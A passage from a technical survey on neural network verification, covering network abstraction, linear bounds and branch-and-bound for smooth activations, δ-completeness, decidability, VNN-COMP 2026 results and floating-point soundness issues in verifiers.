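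On the 90 ACAS Xu queries, the loop cut the median time from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes, counting only queries that both versions solved. On the robustness queries, it cut the median from 15 seconds to 0.03 seconds but left 95 queries unsolved, while Marabou alone left 7. Both versions are complete in theory, so the difference in unsolved queries comes from the time limit.

The abstract networks were not always smaller than the originals, because of the copying at the start. For the 90 queries, the network on which the loop reached its answer averaged 385 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, while the original had 310. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. For the robustness queries, the average was only 104 neurons.

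They also found that merging as far as possible at the start was almost always faster than stopping once the abstraction failed on a sample input. Liu, Xing and colleagues found the opposite when they ran the same tool on ACAS Xu with a one-hour limit, at all four disturbance sizes. At a disturbance of 0.03, the tool solved 497 of 900 queries when it stopped merging early and 368 when it merged as far as possible, while NARv solved 893. The best starting point probably depends on the queries and the time limit.

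NARv helped most on hard queries. With the largest perturbation of the digits, Marabou solved 20 of 25 queries with NARv and 7 without it. With the smallest perturbation, Marabou solved all 25 either way, but NARv raised the average time from 60 to 100 seconds. Planet solved every digit query without NARv, but adding NARv reduced its average time by 54 to 78%.

Ostrovsky and colleagues tested CNN-Abs with Marabou on three convolutional digit classifiers of roughly 2,700 to 4,600 neurons, running 900 robustness queries with a one-hour limit. CNN-Abs solved 1.13 times as many as Marabou alone, and its average time on queries both solved was 84.3% of Marabou's. It proved 61 true properties on which Marabou timed out, but gained little on false ones, where it often had to restore the whole network. One likely reason is that CNN-Abs starts by cutting off every neuron in one layer, which disconnects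 the image from the output. A counterexample then fixes values in that layer, but the image that produces them, if there is one, is still unknown.

### The idea in current verifiers

These results do not show how much shrinking the network would help a current verifier. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools for the 2026 competition, and neither Marabou nor Planet is among them. The developers of α,β-CROWN, which placed first, do not mention merging neurons in their description of it.

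*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes how CORA groups neurons with similar bounds, removes them, and adds an interval to the next layer's biases to cover their contribution. The interval covers errors in both directions, so this method does not need to copy neurons into inc and dec classes. However, because the biases are intervals, the network must be converted before an ordinary verifier can check it. The paper combines this abstraction with Marabou to produce checkable proofs, but presents the design as work in progress and leaves its evaluation for later.

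Li, Song and Li keep the network intact and use counterexamples to guide splitting in α,β-CROWN. Like β-CROWN, their method runs the real network on the input that minimises the final linear bound. If that input is a spurious counterexample, the method uses it to choose the next neuron to split. It looks for a neuron that strongly affects the bound and whose upper line is far above the ReLU at that input. It ignores errors from the lower line because α-CROWN can reduce those by tuning the slope.

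For example, suppose two neurons affect the bound equally, one with inputs from −2 to 18 and the other from −4 to 4. If the counterexample gives them inputs of 8 and 0, their upper lines are above their true outputs by 1 and 2, so the method splits the second neuron, although its range is narrower.

On a deep classifier of small colour photographs, the new method reduced the average number of splits from 1,699 with BaBSR's rule to 8, and the average time from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds. On a wide classifier, it increased the number of splits from 33,533 to 52,884 and the time from 25 to 31 seconds, because a few queries became much harder. An existing rule that tries out possible splits before choosing one was faster on average than the new method on three of the four networks.

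## Smooth activation functions: precision without a final exact step

Splitting a ReLU at 0 leaves two straight pieces, so a search that splits every unstable neuron eventually has nothing left to approximate. The sigmoid, tanh and GELU, however, are curved on every interval. The sigmoid is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and tanh is a rescaled sigmoid (tanh z = 2σ(2z) − 1). GELU, which is common in transformers, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

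No finite set of lines equals any of these functions. A verifier can bring linear bounds arbitrarily close to them, but the bounds never become "as precise as the original activation function", which Geng and colleagues' argument requires.

### Linear bounds for a sigmoid

The sigmoid is convex for negative z and concave for positive z. In their α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues explain how to bound the sine function, which has the same pattern between −π and π. The same rules work for the sigmoid:

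- Where the curve is concave, the secant, which joins its two ends, is the lower line, and a tangent is the upper line.
- Where the curve is convex, the secant is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line.
- If the interval contains both parts, the secant may cross the curve, and the verifier then uses a tangent on each side.

On [0, 2], for example, the secant is y = 0.500 + 0.190z. The parallel tangent, which touches the curve near z = 1.07, is y = 0.541 + 0.190z, so the gap between the lines is 0.041. On [−2, 2], the best parallel lines are y = 0.473 + 0.204z and y = 0.527 + 0.204z, with a gap of 0.055.

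The table shows how the largest gap changes as a verifier repeatedly halves the interval [−2, 2], with a ReLU for comparison.

| Width of each piece | Largest gap, sigmoid | Largest gap, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no split) | 0.055 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0030 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.00075 | 0 |

The sigmoid starts with a much smaller gap, but the gap never reaches 0. On a piece of width w that does not cross 0, the gap is at most w²/8 times the sigmoid's largest second derivative, which is about 0.096. The limit is therefore 0.012w², so halving the width divides the gap by about four. Getting the gap below one millionth for a single neuron takes nine rounds of halving, which produce 512 pieces.

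A better relaxation doesn't remove the need for splitting. Mao and colleagues extend their convex barrier from ReLU networks to sigmoid and tanh networks. A convex set can include outputs that the neurons can't produce. For example, if two neurons compute σ(x) and σ(2x), their outputs trace a curve as x varies. A convex set that contains the points for x = −2 and x = 0 also contains their midpoint, (0.31, 0.26), but when the first output is 0.31, the second is 0.17.

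With ReLUs, finitely many splits produce pieces on which every layer's outputs form a convex set, and the best layerwise relaxation is exact there. The curve in this example isn't straight on any interval, so no finite number of splits can produce such pieces.

### When splitting the input region ends

Since no split makes a sigmoid exact, a proof has to succeed despite some remaining error. Suppose the verifier splits the input region into boxes and, for some constant L, its lower bound on F in a box with longest side w is never more than L·w below the true minimum there. Whether the search ends depends on m, the minimum of F over the whole region.

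If m is above 0, the bound on every box is at least m − L·w, so the search ends at the latest when L·w is below m. If m is below 0, F is also negative in a neighbourhood of the minimum because it is continuous. Once the boxes are small enough, one lies entirely inside that neighbourhood, and testing any point in it reveals the violation.

If m is exactly 0, the search may never end. Take

F(x) = 2σ(1) − σ(x + 2/3) − σ(4/3 − x)

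for x in [0, 1], where the first term comes from a neuron with weight 0 and bias 1. F is 0 at x = 1/3 and positive everywhere else, so the property F > 0 is false. Repeated halving never finishes here, just as with the earlier ReLU network for |x − 1/3|. Splitting on the neurons solved that query by leaving a linear program, but no split of a sigmoid does.

A minimum of exactly 0 is routine in control. To prove that a controller steers a system to its resting state, engineers look for a function V that is 0 at rest, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. At rest, V is 0 before and after the step, so the decrease is exactly 0. Li and colleagues therefore let V increase by less than a small tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ in their code example.

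Their tutorial calls this kind of input splitting a "complete verifier", although the tool accepts sigmoid, tanh, GELU and sine. For these functions the label is accurate only if m is not exactly 0, and even then the search can take far too long. With L = 1 and m = 0.01, the sides of the boxes may have to shrink to about 0.01. A unit cube with five inputs could then need about 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ boxes in the worst case, or a million batches on a graphics processor that handles 10,000 boxes at once. This worst case occurs only if F stays close to m over most of the region, since boxes where F is larger pass earlier.

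The estimate L·w is also pessimistic for CROWN on smooth networks. The gap between CROWN's upper and lower lines shrinks in proportion to w², and so does its error on F, although the constant can be very large for a deep network. If the error were w² instead of w, about 10⁵ boxes with sides of about 0.1 would be enough. ReLUs don't have this advantage when their input crosses 0, because the gap can then be as large as a quarter of the input's range.

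### Accepting an error of size δ

A verifier can guarantee that it finishes by treating a near-violation as a violation. It is *δ-complete* if it always ends with either a proof that F > 0 throughout X or an input x with F(x) ≤ δ, where the user chooses δ > 0. A proof is as reliable as before, but the returned input may satisfy the property by a margin of up to δ.

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, present a verifier of this kind called Charon. For each box, it works as follows.

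1. It uses gradient descent to look for the input x* with the lowest value of F.
2. If F(x*) ≤ δ, it returns x* as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, it tries to prove the property on the box with intervals, zonotopes, or a limited union of either.
4. If the proof fails, it cuts the box in two along one input and repeats the procedure on both parts.

A policy learned from 12 training queries chooses the abstraction and the cut.

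If step 2 tests whether F(x*) ≤ 0, the procedure might never finish, because gradient descent can miss the lowest point however small the box is. Anderson and colleagues point out that an optimiser that always found the lowest point would settle every query without any abstraction.

Charon's termination theorem assumes that every cut shrinks the diameter of the box (the largest distance between two of its points) by at least some fixed factor, and that the diameter of the abstract output set is at most a constant times the diameter of the box. After enough cuts, the abstraction's range for F is therefore narrower than δ. If F(x*) is then at most δ, Charon returns x*. If F(x*) is above δ, every value in the range is above 0, and the proof succeeds. This argument holds for any point x* in the box, so gradient descent doesn't have to find the minimum.

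To satisfy the first assumption, the policy has to keep cutting the longer sides of a box and never cut at its edge. Anderson and colleagues write that the second condition makes the assumption easy to enforce, but if the policy keeps cutting a square along the same input, the pieces become thin strips whose diameter never falls below the length of the uncut side. Even when the policy meets both conditions, halving the diameter for an image with 784 pixels takes 784 successive cuts, so the theorem guarantees termination but not a practical running time.

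Charon's experiments used only ReLU networks, on which it solved 2.6 times as many queries as ReluVal. But the termination argument doesn't depend on the ReLU, so it also covers sigmoid and tanh networks.

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, offer a similar guarantee under a different name. Their verifier, E-Globe, searches for the minimum m of a ReLU network from both sides. β-CROWN supplies a lower bound l. For the upper bound u, E-Globe writes each unstable ReLU's input as z = p − q, with p and q both at least 0 and pq = 0, which forces p to equal ReLU(z). A nonlinear solver then looks for a low value of F under these constraints. The solver may stop at a local minimum, but any solution corresponds to a real input, so its value of F can't be below m. (In practice, the solver allows pq to be very slightly above 0.)

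E-Globe returns "safe" if l is above 0 and "unsafe" if u is below 0. Otherwise, it keeps splitting until u − l is at most a chosen ε. The table compares the possible answers when ε and δ are equal.

| True minimum m | Complete verifier | δ-complete verifier | E-Globe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above δ | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Above 0, up to δ | Holds | Holds, or an input with F ≤ δ | Holds, or an interval containing 0 |
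| From −δ to 0 | Violated | An input with F ≤ δ | Violated, or an interval containing 0 |
| Below −δ | Violated | An input with F ≤ δ | Violated |

Li, Kazi and colleagues class E-Globe as formally incomplete, even though β-CROWN with splitting is complete for the same networks. The incompleteness comes from stopping once the gap is small. But if E-Globe stops with an interval containing 0, the input that gave the upper bound has F ≤ ε, and a δ-complete verifier may return such an input. E-Globe is therefore δ-complete. In the last row, it is more informative than Charon, which may return a harmless input when a serious violation exists elsewhere.

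### Splitting neurons at other points

Splitting the input region is impractical for images, so a verifier for smooth networks needs a way to split neurons. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB divides a neuron's input range [l, u] at a point p into [l, p] and [p, u], computes new bounding lines for each part, and enforces the split with multipliers, as β-CROWN does.

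For a ReLU, the only sensible p is 0. For other functions, GenBaB chooses the p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two parts. It computes these points before verification starts, for ranges between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, and stores them in a table. This took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, and GenBaB reuses the table for every query on that network. During the search, it looks up the closest range, and if the stored point doesn't fit, it splits in the middle.

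The method also covers functions of two inputs, such as the products in transformers and LSTMs (networks that process sequences). If several functions use the same value, GenBaB chooses p using the sum of their areas.

The choice of split point p makes little difference for a sigmoid. On [0, 4], the best point is about 1.8, which reduces the area by only 4% compared with splitting at 2. The choice of which neuron to split matters more. Comparing the candidates exactly would require a full backward pass for each one. BaBSR's rule, designed for ReLUs, saves time by going back only one layer and ignoring the remaining terms. GenBaB instead stores linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's inputs, and uses them to go directly from the candidate neuron to the input.

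Shi and colleagues tested both choices on networks that classify small colour photographs. For each network, they used 100 images that plain CROWN could not verify and for which an attack found no violation, and they allowed 300 seconds per image. The table shows how many images were proved robust, with network sizes written as layers × neurons per layer.

| Network | No splitting | BaBSR's rule, split in the middle | GenBaB's rule, split in the middle | GenBaB's rule and split points |
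|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Splitting helped on every one of these networks, although on the largest GenBaB did no better than the older rule. It didn't help on a different network, a digit classifier with nine sigmoid layers. There the verifier proved 62 of 100 images with or without splitting, while the attack gave an upper bound of 92. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose for splitting to help.

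Across four vision transformers, splitting raised the number of proofs from 22 to 242, out of 300 images on which the attack had failed. These models also contain ReLUs, and splitting only the ReLUs gave 235 proofs, so most of the gain is not evidence for splitting smooth functions.

GenBaB settled all 23 queries on a power-grid benchmark, where a network proposes a plan for running power plants and the property includes physical constraints with sines, products and squares. An attack found a violation in one query, and GenBaB proved the other 22. It proved 16 without splitting and 21 when it split only ReLUs using the same rule.

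Shi and colleagues don't claim that GenBaB is complete. The search runs until no cases remain or time runs out. If it kept narrowing every neuron's range and the multipliers converged, the error would approach 0, and the search would eventually prove any property with m above 0. But the splitting rule doesn't guarantee that every range keeps narrowing, because it may split the same neurons repeatedly. GenBaB doesn't recompute the ranges of the other neurons after a split, so a neuron that is never split keeps its original error.

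### Whether any complete verifier can exist

A class of queries is decidable if some algorithm answers each one correctly in finite time. Queries on ReLU networks are decidable, but nobody knows whether queries on sigmoid and tanh networks are.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects the question to a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had shown that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparison and logical operators, including "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether this remains true when the statements can also use the exponential function, and the problem is still open.

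Theorem 1 of Isac and colleagues states that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations, where NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), is decidable exactly when Tarski's extended theory is. One direction is simple because y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ, and tanh and NLReLU have similar translations. An algorithm that decides this theory could therefore decide every verification query.

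The other direction uses the activations to build a logarithm. For x of at least 1, ln x equals NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1,

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x),

because the inverse functions contribute ln x − ln(1 + x) and NLReLU adds back ln(1 + x). A query can express an inverse by introducing a variable a and requiring σ(a) = x. Logarithms then give multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive numbers. A theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie shows that formulas built from these parts are enough to settle Tarski's problem.

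The theorem shows that whether reachability is decidable for activations such as sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to an open problem. It therefore doesn't support the statement in Antal and colleagues' 2025 paper that reachability for these activations is "in most cases undecidable". Macintyre and Wilkie proved that Tarski's extended theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true, so a proof that sigmoid networks are undecidable would refute that conjecture. Isac and colleagues mention a related theory that is undecidable, but it includes the sine function as well as the exponential.

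The equivalence also needs NLReLU, which few networks use. Without it, only the simple direction remains, which is that verification is decidable if Tarski's extended theory is. Verification of sigmoid and tanh networks could therefore be decidable even if the theory is not. The theorem's queries are broader than usual, because their inputs need not lie in a bounded box. On a closed box, input splitting with shrinking error already decides every query whose minimum isn't 0, so the only open question is whether an algorithm can always recognise a minimum of exactly 0.

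Isac and colleagues cite two earlier results on easier versions of the problem. Verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer. Computing the range of a network's output to within a chosen error ε is NP-complete for a broad class of activations that includes the ReLU and the sigmoid.

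## What completeness delivers within a time limit

A complete verifier for ReLU networks always finishes, but it may have to check up to 2ᵏ cases, where k is the number of unstable neurons. With 60 unstable neurons, this could take more than 36,000 years at a million cases per second. In practice, the value of completeness depends on how many more queries the search settles within the time limit.

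### The 2026 competition

The best recent evidence comes from VNN-COMP 2026, a competition reported by Ladner and colleagues. Its regular track had 3,373 queries, grouped into 24 benchmarks of related queries. Each benchmark's proposer set its time limits, which averaged about 2 minutes 20 seconds per query and ranged from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to about 20 minutes for a large image classifier. Each team chose one of several equally priced rented machines, some of which had a graphics processor.

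Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored 0 for "unknown" or a timeout. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, for a maximum possible total of 2,400.

The report mentions eleven teams but lists thirteen tools. Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University each entered two tools, which probably explains the difference. The table gives the results for the top four and for SuperSimple, which came ninth.

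| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Violations found | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 265 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 694 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 736 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,822 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries. Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook, was close behind at 92%. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It combines methods that other verifiers already used, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and tuned ReLU slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new".

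### How far a verifier gets without splitting

We can estimate what the search adds by comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, wrote as a deliberately minimal baseline. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample with PGD, the gradient-based attack, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of these settles the query. α,β-CROWN uses the same kinds of bounds but can go on to split the query into cases.

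SuperSimple solved nothing on eight of the 24 benchmarks, probably for technical reasons on at least some of them. For example, seven tools solved every query on an aircraft maintenance benchmark, while SuperSimple found none of the benchmark's 17 violations. On the other 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple found 93% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 34% as many proofs. The table shows some of these benchmarks.

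| Benchmark | Task of the networks | Proofs: SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN | Violations: SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | Detecting malware | 120 / 121 | 29 / 29 |
| CORA | Classifying images | 21 / 25 | 126 / 127 |
| SafeNLP | Classifying sentences | 161 / 418 | 662 / 662 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 54 / 139 | 38 / 47 |
| ReluSplitter | Older tasks, some with rewritten networks | 28 / 96 | 24 / 24 |
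| Challenging Certified Training | Classifying images | 0 / 27 | 11 / 11 |
| CIFAR100 | Classifying images | 0 / 127 | 33 / 33 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 0 / 139 | 35 / 38 |
| SoundnessBench | Synthetic tests | 11 / 14 | 0 / 45 |

Case splitting accounts for only part of the difference. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and mixed-integer programming, and its developers chose its settings for the competition. It ran on a GPU, while SuperSimple ran on a CPU with 64 virtual cores. The zeros for CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet are partly due to α,β-CROWN's developers, who built those benchmarks and left out queries that plain CROWN could prove.

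ACAS Xu and SafeNLP give a fairer comparison because their networks are small. The SafeNLP networks have only 128 ReLUs and 30 inputs each. Bounding such a network once takes little time on any machine, so imprecision is the most likely reason for SuperSimple's failures. α,β-CROWN proved more than twice as many properties as SuperSimple on both benchmarks.

Splitting can prove many properties even with poor bounds. Another entrant, Agate, uses interval propagation, which gives loose bounds, but repeatedly splits the input region. It proved 85 of the ACAS Xu properties, while SuperSimple, whose bounds are much tighter, proved 54. Agate still came last overall because a bug spoiled its counterexamples. On MalBeWare, where the networks have about 4,000 inputs instead of the five in ACAS Xu, Agate proved nothing and SuperSimple proved 120 properties.

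ReluSplitter tests the effect of unstable neurons more directly. It rewrites the network in an existing query so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. The benchmark mixes the rewritten networks with the originals. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 queries, while SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 true properties.

For finding violations, a good attack usually matters more than completeness. SuperSimple found every violation that α,β-CROWN found on SafeNLP, ReluSplitter and CIFAR100. SoundnessBench is an exception because it contains counterexamples deliberately placed where attacks such as PGD were unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these, and SuperSimple found none.

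### Queries that outlast the search

Kaulen also proposed the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. Before choosing its queries, he ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be certifiable, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out. Running those queries one at a time would take almost 35 days.

Timeouts also leave the network's overall robustness uncertain, because any image that timed out might be robust. The last column adds the timeouts to the proofs to give the highest share of images that could be robust. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and each pair compares it with a wider version.

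| Images and size of disturbance | Network | Proved robust | Timed out | Highest possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
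| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In the first pair, CNN-7 looks better by almost six percentage points, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network could be more robust. The ranges also overlap in the other pairs. Although the verifier is complete for these networks, it did not determine for any pair which network is more robust on the test images, even after 60,000 queries.

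These newer results show that some certifiably trained networks leave more than a little for a complete verifier to do, contrary to what the earlier measurements by Salman and colleagues suggested.

For the competition, Kaulen picked ten queries per network, spread over different running times. α,β-CROWN had solved 42 of these 60 queries within 1,000 seconds and timed out on the other 18. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, it solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. α,β-CROWN seems to have solved few more queries with the extra eleven minutes in the earlier runs, though the machines and settings may have differed.

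### Whether one verifier is enough

α,β-CROWN has now won the competition six years in a row. In 2025 it finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it had the highest score, sometimes jointly, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks.

Vibecheck beat α,β-CROWN by one query on TinyImageNet, and α,β-CROWN lost first place on SoundnessBench because of a wrong answer. The remaining exception is a benchmark of 200 queries on vision transformers. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's result may be unreliable, because it proved only 35 properties on CIFAR100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes images on which an attack succeeded, so a false proof would be hard to detect.

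König (2025) points out in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that rankings like these can hide differences between tools. Two verifiers that each solve 80% of a benchmark may not solve the same 80%. Competition results also depend on developers adapting their tools to the benchmarks, which an ordinary user may not know how to do.

König therefore ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 classifiers of handwritten digits or small colour photographs, using 100 images per network and a one-hour limit per query. The table gives his results for the three verifiers that use graphics processors, on ReLU networks without max-pooling layers. BaDNB is another branch-and-bound verifier that computes its bounds from a dual problem.

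| Images | Verifier | Solved, of 2,500 | Solved by neither of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 |
| Digits | MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 |
| Digits | BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 |
| Photographs | α,β-CROWN | 1,828 | 7 |
| Photographs | MN-BaB | 1,639 | 20 |
| Photographs | BaDNB | 2,332 | 250 |

On the digits, α,β-CROWN solved the most queries, but adding it to the other two verifiers would not have solved any more. On the photographs, BaDNB was clearly the best. Verifiers that run on CPUs also had different strengths. On the photographs, running Neurify and VeriNet for half an hour each solved 963 queries, while running Neurify alone for a full hour solved 915 and running VeriNet alone for an hour solved 841.

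Some of these differences come from the software rather than the algorithms. Many tools could not load every network, or stopped with an undefined error. On the photographs, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB both failed in this way on some queries, and Neurify rejected many of the digit networks because of their input shape. The study also used older versions of the tools. Its results are good evidence that someone using default settings should try more than one verifier, but weaker evidence that current, carefully configured verifiers differ as much.

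König also compared the tools at equal cost. Renting a machine with a graphics processor cost about 47 times as much per hour as a basic one, so he cut the time limit for the three tools that need a graphics processor from an hour to about 77 seconds. They were still the cheapest choice in many cases. But on the digit networks with ReLUs, Marabou, which runs on an ordinary processor, solved the most queries that no other tool could solve, with all the disturbance sizes he tested combined.

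### How large a network can be

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all of the network's 18 properties, with a time limit that averaged 20 minutes per property. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Some properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to as many as all 150,528 input values. If only a few pixels can change, most neurons probably remain stable, so the verifier has little to search.

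A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 queries unsolved. Another benchmark involves proving the stability of a flight controller, a ReLU network that Ladner and colleagues list as having only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of these queries, including 68 proofs. PyRAT found eight violations and proved nothing. Its developers stated in the 2025 report that it is complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", but the average time limit here was 27 seconds.

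Bound propagation alone can handle larger networks because it does not have to store data for many cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which has more than a billion weights. It needed about 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, or 13.5 on each of two. This was a test of memory use, so it shows CROWN can compute bounds for a network this large, but not that the bounds are tight enough to prove anything useful.

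For complete search, each of two processors stored part of each weight matrix, and a layer's full matrix was assembled only when the verifier needed it. The bounds were identical to those from a single processor, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. With this method, α,β-CROWN completed a proof for the larger CIFAR100 network, which has about 3.8 million parameters. But the slopes α need more memory than the weights during the search, so dividing the weights among more processors will not by itself make complete search possible on much larger networks.

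### What to do after a timeout

A timeout, like any other "unknown" result, doesn't establish whether the property holds, even if an attack has also failed. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to treat the query as unproved, and anyone reporting the share of robust images should count the timeout as a failure.

A longer run may turn a timeout into an answer, but the extra time can achieve little. If each further level of splitting doubles the number of cases, doubling the time limit allows only one more level. König's results suggest that giving the extra time to a different verifier can be better. Other options are to prove the property for a smaller region or to retrain the network so that it is easier to verify.

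An incomplete verifier is the better choice when its bounds are usually tight enough. On MalBeWare, SuperSimple came within one proof of α,β-CROWN's total and used no graphics processor or commercial licence. An incomplete verifier also makes sense when the network is too large for a search, or when training needs bounds at every step and loose ones are acceptable. For smooth activation functions, often no complete verifier is available.

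A user with a single important query on a ReLU network of moderate size has little reason to stop at an incomplete method. α,β-CROWN computes quick bounds before it splits, so an easy query takes little more time than it would with SuperSimple, and a hard one may still be decided. With thousands of queries, a user can run an attack and α-CROWN on all of them, then use the remaining time for a complete search of the undecided ones. On ACAS Xu, the first stage would settle about half of the 186 queries, judging by SuperSimple's results, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds each.

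## Rounding errors, bugs and checkable proofs

The completeness proofs for all these methods assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Almost every network and most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. If rounding leads a verifier to "prove" a false property, the verifier is not sound, and therefore not complete. A bug can have the same result.

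### How a sum goes wrong

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can represent 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. If a computer adds 1 to 16,777,216 in this format, it rounds the result back to 16,777,216 and the 1 disappears. Working from left to right, it gets

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0,

although the true answer is 1. If it subtracts first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, it gets 1. With 64-bit numbers both orders give 1, but the same problem appears at 2⁵³.

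The input to a neuron is a sum of many products, so its computed value can depend on the order of addition. This order varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs that the program processes at once. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next.

The errors are usually tiny, so they matter most when F comes very close to 0. For example, let

F(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 3x) = |3x − 1|

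for x in [0, 1]. Over the real numbers, the property F > 0 fails at x = 1/3 and nowhere else. No binary floating-point number equals 1/3, so if only floating-point inputs count, the property holds. But a program that rounds after every operation can still output 0. Given the 64-bit number closest to 1/3, it rounds 3x to exactly 1, and the property fails again. The right answer therefore depends on whether the query is about the real-number function, its exact values at floating-point inputs, or the program.

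### Attacks on the verifier's arithmetic

In 2020, Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker could exploit rounding errors to undermine the results of verifiers, including one presented as complete. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues attacked the mixed-integer solver inside a verifier. Such solvers also work in floating point, and their shortcuts can break soundness, so they may report that no counterexample exists when one does.

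Szász and colleagues later tried this attack on several tools. It succeeded against MN-BaB, RefinePoly and the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify. It failed against β-CROWN in 64-bit arithmetic and against DeepPoly.

RefinePoly adds a mixed-integer solver to DeepPoly to make it complete, but on this test the solver made the tool unsound. α,β-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks, so it may have a similar weakness there, although the experiment did not test that mode.

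### The network that actually runs

A correct proof about a network that computes with real numbers may not cover the program people run, which rounds its results. A careful verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, which is called outward rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it encloses 2²⁴ + 1 between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives the interval [0, 2], which contains both the true answer, 1, and the 0 that an ordinary program computes.

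If the verifier subtracts first, it gets the interval [1, 1]. This is a correct bound on the true answer, but it excludes the 0 that the deployed network may produce by adding in the other order.

Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds from interval propagation contain the deployed network's output if the order of addition is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the deployed network may add in any order, a verifier that picks an unsuitable order can miss a possible output. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest does not prevent this. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

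A tighter relaxation does not help. For a sum of constants, CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic, and zonotope methods give only slightly wider intervals. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help either, because it would still verify the real-number network.

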